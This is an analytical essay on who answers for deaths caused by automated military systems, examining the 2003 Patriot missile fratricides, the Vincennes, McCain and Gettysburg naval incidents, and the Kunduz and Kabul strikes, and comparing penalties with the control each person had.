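
None of these studies observed a real inquiry, which might reach different conclusions. Participants learn who did what from a vignette, whereas investigators have to find out, and the software's part can be the hardest to establish. They can ask an officer why she approved a strike, but they may need the contractor's engineers to explain why the program recommended it. If the logs are missing or nobody can interpret them, the report will probably contain much more about the officer's mistakes than the program's.

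Most vignettes also let people blame everyone at once. In Kneer and Christen's experiment, participants could give the AI pilot a high rating without giving the general a lower one. A commander deciding on discipline can reprimand or relieve people in the chain of command, but cannot discipline a program or its manufacturer. Nguyen's second round is more realistic in this respect, though her jurors could still blame the company. They might have been quite willing to, since earlier research that she and her colleagues cite found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals.

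Military investigators have also spent their careers under the doctrine of full responsibility. They may be harsher on a commander than the public would be, because a superior who has lost confidence in an officer can ask to have the officer relieved of command without deciding how to divide the fault. They could instead be more lenient if Malle and Scheutz are right that people excuse those whose situation they can imagine, since fellow officers should be able to imagine making a rushed decision more easily than civilians can. The superiors who receive the report may also prefer one conclusion for their own reasons, particularly if they ordered the system into service.

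An inquiry's written reasons might not reveal such preferences. In the last round of Nguyen's experiment, participants saw how their division of fault would change what the victim received and what the company and user owed. They rarely responded by moving their verdicts across a threshold where the payments changed sharply. When they did, they gave a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money.

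## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the U.S. Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Armed forces use the term "fratricide" for mistakenly killing their own or allied personnel. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Several official bodies investigated, and enough of their findings are public to compare what the crews saw on their screens with what the Army had learned before the war.

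The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. Its errors should therefore have been easier to foresee than those of the learning machines that worried Matthias, and some people did foresee them.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

Two soldiers run a Patriot battery's engagements from radar screens in a compartment on a truck. The radar tracks an object, the computer classifies it, and a symbol on the screen marks it as a friend, an unknown or a type of threat. A battalion command post links several batteries and can confirm a track or give orders to fire.

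The computer classifies objects by characteristics such as their flight profile and whether they answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends a coded radio query, and a device aboard a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The codes used in Iraq included the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the device may be broken or the battery may lack the right code.

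In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the engineering psychologist John Hawley, draws on his more than 35 years of work with the Patriot and similar systems, much of it for the Army. Hawley thinks the main problem with automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, because operators have few points at which they can influence an engagement once it begins.

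Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where aircraft fly, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance was to leave automatic mode off. Crews began using the mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement.

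The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, the panel counted only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones.

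### The Tornado on 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado (tail number ZG710) was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. One battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at its crew. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

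The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the conclusions of an RAF Board of Inquiry that investigated in parallel with the U.S. Army. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested it before engine start and found it working. The Patriot battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications suite was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Patriot crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that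 would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

According to the British board, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably better, since the board had witness statements from both Britain and the United States, and Hawley mentions the time only in passing.

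Even with a minute to decide, the crew had little information for checking the computer's classification. Skitka's students could compare a wrong instruction with accurate gauges. This crew's main check was the IFF query, but the computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the same broken device misled both the computer and the crew.

The crew could also have waited, and the board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may not survive, and the Army had taught these soldiers to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The crew controlled the launch, but other people had decided almost everything that would have helped them judge when to fire.

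The American and British announcements stressed different causes. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The British board listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors. Five others concerned the Patriot's criteria, its rules of engagement, its IFF procedures, its doctrine and training, and the battery's isolation. The remaining two were British or shared failings in planning aircraft routes and in giving aircrew misleading instructions about flying without IFF.

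Some people initially blamed the dead airmen. In *Blue On Blue*, the television reporter Robert Riggs (2004) writes that word reached another Patriot battery that the airmen were at fault. He also cites news accounts that they had failed to switch on their IFF. The British board concluded that the navigator had not disabled the IFF, deliberately or by accident.

### The F-16 on 24 March

The following day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile that homed in on the radar and damaged it, but no American was hurt, according to Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board found that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

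Much less is public about this incident. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If that is right, nobody was supervising the system when the radar locked on, so there is no point in asking what the operators should have checked. The Defense Science Board's published summary includes neither this claim nor any account of how the computer had classified the jet. Central Command promised an investigation to identify changes in procedure.

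The pilot made much the same mistake as the crew who had shot down the Tornado. He also fired in self-defence at an ally he had misidentified, and only luck kept him from killing anyone. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said the pilot "did the right thing". The Patriot crew seem to deserve the same allowance, since they had less information and a more alarming symbol in front of them.

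Other pilots had similar encounters. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes Benjamin Lambeth's report that more than a few aircrews had to manoeuvre sharply, release decoys and radio for help to make a Patriot radar break its lock. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of the Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down until it knew why it was shooting down planes.

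### The F/A-18 on 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army added a safeguard. As Hawley describes, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the computers in automatic mode. The system could not fire in this state, but if a hostile track was on the screen when someone returned a launcher to ready, the computer would fire at it without further orders.

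Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two U.S. Navy F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. Patriot crews in the area were on high alert because intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads. One battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the battalion command post designated it a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the fighting, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target.

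Central Command's investigators found that these reports had made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Riggs's sources told him that the screen at the second battery, Echo, showed a highly credible missile, launched from Iraq and predicted to hit Echo's own position. It did not resemble any false track the soldiers had seen before. Pressing a tab would have shown them whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but two Patriots were launched before anyone pressed it, and White was killed.

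Accounts differ on whether anybody decided to fire. In Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the post's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot that a ready launcher would fire, and the first available one did. Hawley's version is probably closer to what happened, because his team had read documents from the official inquiries and Riggs's sources also describe an order to ready the launchers. If so, the safeguard meant that a routine instruction had the same effect as an order to fire.

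The track also did not correspond to a real missile, and Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". In Hawley's reconstruction, the Patriot interceptor flew towards where the missile should have been, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18.

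The operators had good reason to take a second battery's report as confirmation. But if the fault arose from several radars tracking one aircraft, the reports were not independent, and the fault may even have caused them to agree.

About 100 miles to the south, the screen of a third battery, Alpha, then changed the other F/A-18's label from unknown object to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources told him that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. So soldiers could detect the error with the equipment they had. But Alpha was farther from the front and had more time, while Echo's crew believed they were seconds from being hit, so Alpha's success doesn't show that Echo's crew were careless.

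The next day Echo's screen showed 15 missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command post. Its officers had authority to fire in that situation, but they held back because they no longer trusted the system. They had learned this caution from experience rather than from their training.

According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working on the night White died. Riggs had heard soldiers complain that the recorders often broke down and that spares were scarce. The Defense Science Board also noted that investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes of the three incidents. Anyone judging the crews therefore has to rely heavily on people's memories of events that lasted a few seconds.

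### What the Army knew before the war

No operator could have known from the symbol alone that a particular object marked as a missile was really an aircraft. But several people in and around the Army had foreseen this kind of error.

Before the Patriot was first fielded, Hawley worked on studies that supported the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. After the 1991 war, he heard anecdotal reports of near misses in that mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". In the meantime, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience.

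Hawley is partly describing his own foresight, and Ding relies heavily on him, so their accounts are not independent. But test results support them. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem and the operators' training did not cover it. Ding quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that testers had specifically identified the risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which is what happened to the Tornado.

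Coyle told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that joint tests since the early 1990s had revealed communications problems when air defence systems were used to distinguish friends from foes. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the board "remains puzzled" about why nobody had gathered enough support for a robust fix.

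Ghost tracks were less familiar, but they had appeared before the invasion. A Patriot battery in Jordan had encountered them, and according to an internal Army briefing obtained by the research group GlobalSecurity.org, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs, who was embedded with Echo's battalion in Kuwait, saw soldiers watching an apparent missile on their screens. An employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

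The battalion commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. One of the commander's officers wrote daily reports about the false tracks and said the reports went to higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. White's father said no one had told the pilots about the danger.

Echo's soldiers may therefore have known more about false tracks than the crew that shot down the Tornado, and it is fairer to ask them why they did not check the speed. But they had not found a reliable way to tell false tracks from real ones, and the track that led to White's death looked unlike those they had learned to doubt. The commanders and engineers who received their reports had weeks rather than seconds to act.

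The Army had reasons to favour quick firing. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. A crew slower to fire might have let one through.

Yet the failure at Dhahran also came from a known fault. Ding recounts that the Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the system for so long.

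The Patriot's testers had found its faults, but the soldiers who had to allow for them did not learn about them in training. The commanders who used the Patriot in 2003 were therefore in a worse position than the colonel whose army had told her about the 2% error rate.

### Who answered for the deaths

Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. It did not charge or discipline anyone.

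After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". This leaves unclear whether the director received the reprimand, because the Army treats a reprimand as an administrative measure rather than a punishment. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, but the spokeswoman did not know its outcome.

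The director had some control, since he gave the order that led to the launch and could reasonably be expected to know which mode his batteries were in. A reprimand on those grounds would have been defensible, though severe. Blaming him for not stopping the missiles in flight is harder to justify, because he would have had to recognise within seconds an error that the crews of two batteries and his own command post had just missed. Whoever combined standby launchers with automatic mode had created the hazard and had much more time to notice it.

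Under the doctrine of full responsibility, his battalion and brigade commanders were also responsible for the shootdown. The published findings record no penalty for them, for the Army office that managed the Patriot program, or for Raytheon. An unpublished reprimand or a stalled promotion is possible, and the full reports of the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board are classified. If anyone senior was held to account, the public and the families had no way of knowing.

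The British board criticised the Patriot's programmed criteria, and the Defense Science Board panel criticised its software, displays and operating philosophy. Ding's argument that military boards tend to avoid the design process, because their members are usually operators who do not want to implicate senior procurement officials, is therefore only partly true here. The Defense Science Board panel criticised the design even though its government adviser came from the Army's program office for missile defence and Raytheon was among those who briefed it. But its task was to draw lessons for future development, and it did not identify who had left the IFF problem unfixed.

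Some in the Army also blamed the operators. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate what he called a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews. The researchers, who called their work the Patriot Vigilance project, concluded that the crews' failings stemmed from decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. If the Army had stopped at Vane's first description, the crews would have become a moral crumple zone, much like the operators at Three Mile Island.

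White's father told Riggs he worried that the Army would make scapegoats of low-ranking soldiers, and after the findings came out he said he did not hold "these young men" responsible. Central Command's leniency towards the crews therefore seems fair, at least for the Tornado. Accountability failed higher up, because the people who had chosen the classification criteria, shortened the training or left known faults in place had more control than the crews and faced no visible consequences.

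### Which faults the Army fixed

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get approval. Hawley writes that the change in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

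Engineers then replaced the improvised use of standby with a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that operators using it must explicitly consent to each engagement. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 in training and to show operators how to query a classification. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations.

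Retraining the crews proved harder. The classified report of the Army's inquiry, which Hawley quotes, had concluded that the Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training. In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, partly because the unit had not been properly trained. Army evaluators concluded that the software required more skill than the Army's training standard provided. The official request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

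That test also changed what commanders could later claim not to have foreseen. The crew that shot down the Tornado could reasonably point to their training as an excuse. But once the Army had seen similar errors recur in its own test, three years after the deaths, it could no longer treat them as surprises. A senior officer who then sent out another crew with the same training would have knowingly taken a risk.

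Hawley's team spent five years trying to improve the training. They demonstrated a course in which experts coached operators through difficult cases, and the air defence community liked it enough to let units acquire the extra training equipment. But there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team thought mattered most. The Army also kept moving soldiers to new posts before they could become expert. In 2011 Hawley quoted Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who had found in the latest test that the Patriot still required more expertise than the training standard provided. When Hawley looked back in 2017, incidents like those in Iraq were still occurring in tests of new software, especially when events did not go as planned.

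## What happened to commanders after other system failures

Central Command disciplined nobody for shooting down the Tornado, but the U.S. Navy prosecuted a captain whose sailors lost control of a new touchscreen steering system. The doctrine of full responsibility applied in both cases. It determines who must answer for a failure, but superiors decide the penalty, so their decisions are good evidence of how the doctrine works in practice. The public record of three naval failures is detailed enough to compare how different ranks were treated. None of the failures involved machine learning, but in each a crew made mistakes with complex automated equipment.

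### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, linked its radar, computers and missiles and was the most advanced of its kind at the time.

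Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, compared the ship's data recordings with the crew's memories in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). The Aegis system had correctly tracked a climbing aircraft and recorded only a civilian transponder code from it. But the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that an F-14 was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

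The F-14 label came from an identification friend or foe query. A sailor selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the equipment kept querying the area around the airport instead of following the aircraft. A military aircraft on the ground probably replied, and the sailor attributed the reply to the airliner. The crew then entered the airliner into Aegis as an F-14.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calls automation bias a primary cause of the shootdown, because Aegis showed the airliner with a fighter's icon and the crew believed it. Fogarty's findings suggest something closer to the opposite, since the crew gave the computer the wrong label and then overlooked its correct altitude readings. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

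The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy doctors advised Fogarty that a petty officer under stress may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out distances that others took for altitudes. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, instead writes that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a U.S. Navy jet, which was descending over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers asked about the old number, so the answer he got correctly described the jet, not the airliner.

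The two accounts are difficult to reconcile, because Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the airliner's track number at the relevant time. If Cox is right, a feature of the software misled the captain, and the petty officer deserves less blame than the inquiry gave him.

Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that it heeled to 32 degrees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. His large screen could not show altitude. The officer advising him on air defence had the correct altitude on his own console but never checked it. David Carlson, the captain of a nearby frigate, was not in the gun battle. He judged from the aircraft's steady climb and lack of radar emissions that it was an airliner, but kept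 this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

Rogers had much more control earlier that morning. Cox recounts that Rogers took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station and that the squadron commander overruled the move. When gunboats fired near the ship's helicopter, Rogers turned back towards them and entered Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders. The admiral who allowed him to open fire on the boats did not know where the ship was. The Pentagon removed the location from the first version of Fogarty's report that it released. Anyone who read that version would have judged Rogers mainly on the last four minutes, when he had the least control.

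Fogarty recommended no action against anyone. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, still issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for passing on reports he had not checked. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advised against the letter. He thought the officer was not culpable, and added that such letters were supposed to be private and this one could no longer be kept private. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the letter.

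The Navy later gave the same officer, Scott Lustig, two commendation medals, one for his part in the gunboat battle, according to a 1990 Washington Post report reproduced in Lockerbie Case's *"Exceptionally meritorious conduct" by USS Vincennes officers* (2015). Rogers received the Legion of Merit when he left the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper* reported that the accompanying letter praised his handling of the gunboats and did not mention the airliner. He later commanded a group that taught tactics to senior officers.

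The crew still took most of the public blame. Time reported that naval leaders had feared for Aegis's reputation until leaked findings blamed its operators. Crowe wrote that the system had performed as designed. But he and Fogarty also proposed design changes so that the large screen could show altitude and the identification equipment would follow a selected aircraft. They recognised that better equipment would have made the mistakes less likely but did not ask who had approved the existing equipment.

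### USS John S. McCain

The Navy was far less forgiving 29 years later. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he ordered a sailor at the next station to take over speed control. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman turned his wheel, saw no response and reported that he had lost steering.

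The crew had also unlinked the controls for the two propellers. When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only the left propeller. The right one continued at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, and the ship swung left into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

Sanchez already distrusted the touchscreen system. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, found that it had issued 63 alerts that month, mostly about steering. To guard against false alarms, Sanchez ran it in a backup mode that gave him more direct control. In the normal mode, sailors at both stations had to confirm a transfer of steering, which would probably have prevented the accidental transfer. In the backup mode, one station could take the steering alone, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed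 the bridge.

Sanchez could foresee trouble with the system but had little chance of foreseeing this particular failure. The Navy's manual did not explain how to carry out some manoeuvres with the system, and the ship's copy was three years out of date. Senior officials had also waived the requirement to carry a technician trained to maintain the system.

But he did make choices that left his crew less able to cope. His navigator and his second-in-command had advised him to bring more sailors on watch before the ship entered the busiest waters. He refused because he wanted the sailors to sleep another hour. The helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship alone only six times.

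The Navy and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the U.S. agency that investigates transport accidents, agreed that the steering had not malfunctioned but explained the collision differently. In its October 2017 report, the Navy listed three causes: the crew lost awareness of their situation, broke the navigation rules and did not know the steering and propulsion systems well enough. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the crew's errors as contributing factors.

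The boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted the board's 27 findings. The board found that the touchscreen's design had made the crew's errors more likely, and that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations. It also found that the sailors were acutely tired and inadequately trained even for basic tasks. But it did not excuse them, finding that the crew would have regained control and probably avoided the tanker if someone on the bridge had pressed the emergency override button when the steering seemed to fail. Miller and colleagues add that many of the crew misunderstood what this button did.

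By late 2017 the Navy's wider review had identified "known vulnerabilities" in how the system transferred steering and thrust, and its investigators had found that nobody had clearly explained them to the crews. In January 2018 Admiral Frank Caldwell, whom the Navy had put in charge of discipline, still recommended courts-martial for Sanchez and for Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training the sailors on the bridge.

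Butler was not on the bridge during the collision. He testified that his own training on the system was about an hour's tutorial and the technical manuals, according to USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018). The McCain was the only ship in its fleet with the system, and the technicians he had asked for never came. He pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and the judge demoted him by one rank. He controlled some of what went wrong, since he admitted clearing sailors from another ship for duty without proper training. But the Navy had given him too little training to teach others the system properly.

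The Navy also charged Sanchez with negligent homicide and hazarding a vessel, but withdrew both charges under a plea agreement, according to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision*. He pleaded guilty to dereliction. The US Navy's *Special and General Courts-Martial Results for May 2018* (2018) lists his sentence as a reprimand and forfeiture of $2,000 a month for three months. Among other duties, he had failed to set a proper watch and to take control of the ship during an equipment failure, according to Navy Times (2018). A captain could do both even with a badly designed touchscreen, so a dereliction charge was easier to justify than a homicide charge.

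The penalties reached well above and below the captain. Bordeaux lost pay and rank. The second-in-command lost his post and received a punitive reprimand. The Navy also fired or forced out five senior commanders above Sanchez, including four admirals. This is much better than punishing only the nearest operator, although the penalties were uneven. Butler told the judge that keeping his rank would be worth another $200,000 in retirement pay, while Sanchez was fined $6,000. Sanchez had also lost his command, so the fine alone understates the consequences for him.

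Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for the people who had developed the system or put it on ships. The Navy chose the system's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, to install the improved version.

The Navy corrected much of what had gone wrong. It warned every destroyer about accidental transfers of control and required captains to assign steering and speed to different sailors, as Sanchez had done that night. A year later it made captains certify that their crews could transfer the controls. It also planned to fit physical throttles and simpler screens to 32 existing destroyers, but the work would take seven years, and crews had to keep using the touchscreens until their ships were refitted.

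### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Its crew mistook an F/A-18 returning to the carrier for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. About a minute later the crew fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times (2025).

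TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* excerpts the Navy's investigation, which describes failures in most of the systems that should have identified the jets. The cruiser's identification friend or foe equipment had broken down several times during the deployment. It was not working that night, and the sailors on watch did not know. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been failing for days. The crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

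Other causes lay in how the Navy had prepared the ship. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the whole group, but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had not helped plan the group's attack on the Houthis the day before. The crew also failed to follow procedures and missed or ignored calls to cease fire, errors that better equipment would not have prevented.

The investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. But they thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's skills. They found his decision to fire imprudent and wrong given "the totality of information available" to him.

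Fogarty had judged Rogers by a different standard, asking whether he had acted prudently given the information he "used", which was what his crew had told him. The Gettysburg investigators counted everything available to the captain, including information his team had failed to give him. Rogers would have been in serious trouble under that standard, since his ship's computer showed that the airliner was climbing. The captain of the Gettysburg would have had a much better defence if investigators had applied Fogarty's standard.

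The choice between these standards could decide many cases involving AI. After a mistaken strike, investigators may well find a reading in the system's logs that contradicted its recommendation. If they treat everything in the logs as available to the commander, they will blame the commander even when nobody could have found that reading in ninety seconds. But if they consider only what staff told the commander, they will excuse a commander who trained the staff badly. It would be fairer to ask what a well-trained team could have found in the time it had, and then who was responsible for any lack of training.

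It is much less clear what happened to the people involved. Captain Justin Hodges left command of the Gettysburg about a month after the shootdown. Air Force Times reports that the Navy "relieved" him, but naval officers also use that word for a routine handover. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions no penalty for him, although it announces that the Truman's captain lost his command over a separate collision. The Navy removed names and punishments from the report. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" across "all the operators involved", and that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

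Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Navy punished the captain, or whether anyone who managed the faulty equipment was held accountable. The Navy disclosed more about its fixes. Officials told reporters that the identification fault affected other ships, that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting problems with Aegis, and that it had started 15 training initiatives. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of naval units.

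### Mistaken strikes at Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show how the military treats similar mistakes when no AI is involved. In October 2015 a gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing at least 42 people. The crew were looking for a nearby building the Taliban had seized. They had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing, and a communications failure kept them from receiving updates. Their headquarters had the hospital's coordinates on a list of protected sites but did not stop the attack.

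Central Command announced in 2016 that 16 people, including a general, had faced administrative or disciplinary action, such as reprimands and suspension from command. None faced criminal charges. Investigators had found that the crew did not know they were attacking a hospital. People outside the aircraft were also punished, which was fair because those on the ground had chosen the target and had better means of checking it.

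In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours because they believed he was preparing a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general found errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. That December the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone involved.

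Crootof attributes both strikes partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. The petty officer on the Vincennes may have made the same kind of mistake, which weakens any claim that automation alone explains such errors. The Kabul decision is also hard to defend as rushed. The officers feared another attack like the bombing at Kabul airport three days earlier, but they had hours in which someone could have questioned whether this man was planning one.

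### Whether the penalties followed control

The table applies the four questions to the five cases.

| Case | Real control? | Could they have known enough? | Consequences in proportion? | Cause found and fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain had much control over entering the battle, but little once the aircraft approached | The ship had the correct altitude, but the main screen could not show it | No. Nobody faced a lasting penalty, and two senior officers received medals | Partly. The inquiry proposed better displays, but accounts of the false descent differ |
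| John S. McCain, 2017 | The captain controlled the watch, but not the system's design | He knew the system was unreliable, but not how a transfer could go wrong | Partly. Penalties reached admirals, but no known developer or buyer | Mostly. New instructions came quickly, new controls slowly |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain controlled the decision to fire, but not how long the ship trained with the group | Investigators thought so, though the watch did not know a key system was down | Unknown. The Navy withheld the penalties | Mostly. The Navy found wider faults and paid for repairs |
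| Kunduz, 2015 | Yes, shared between the aircraft and people on the ground | Yes. Headquarters had the hospital's coordinates | Partly. Penalties reached a general, without criminal charges | Partly. Investigators found the errors, and the military ordered retraining |
| Kabul, 2021 | Yes, over several hours | Probably, if someone had challenged the first assumption | No. Nobody faced punishment | Partly. The inquiry found the errors and proposed new checks |

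People with more control over what happened did not consistently receive heavier penalties. Rogers took his ship into Iranian waters against standing orders and later received a medal, while Butler lost rank for failing to teach a system he barely knew. In the McCain and Kunduz cases, more senior people were also penalized.

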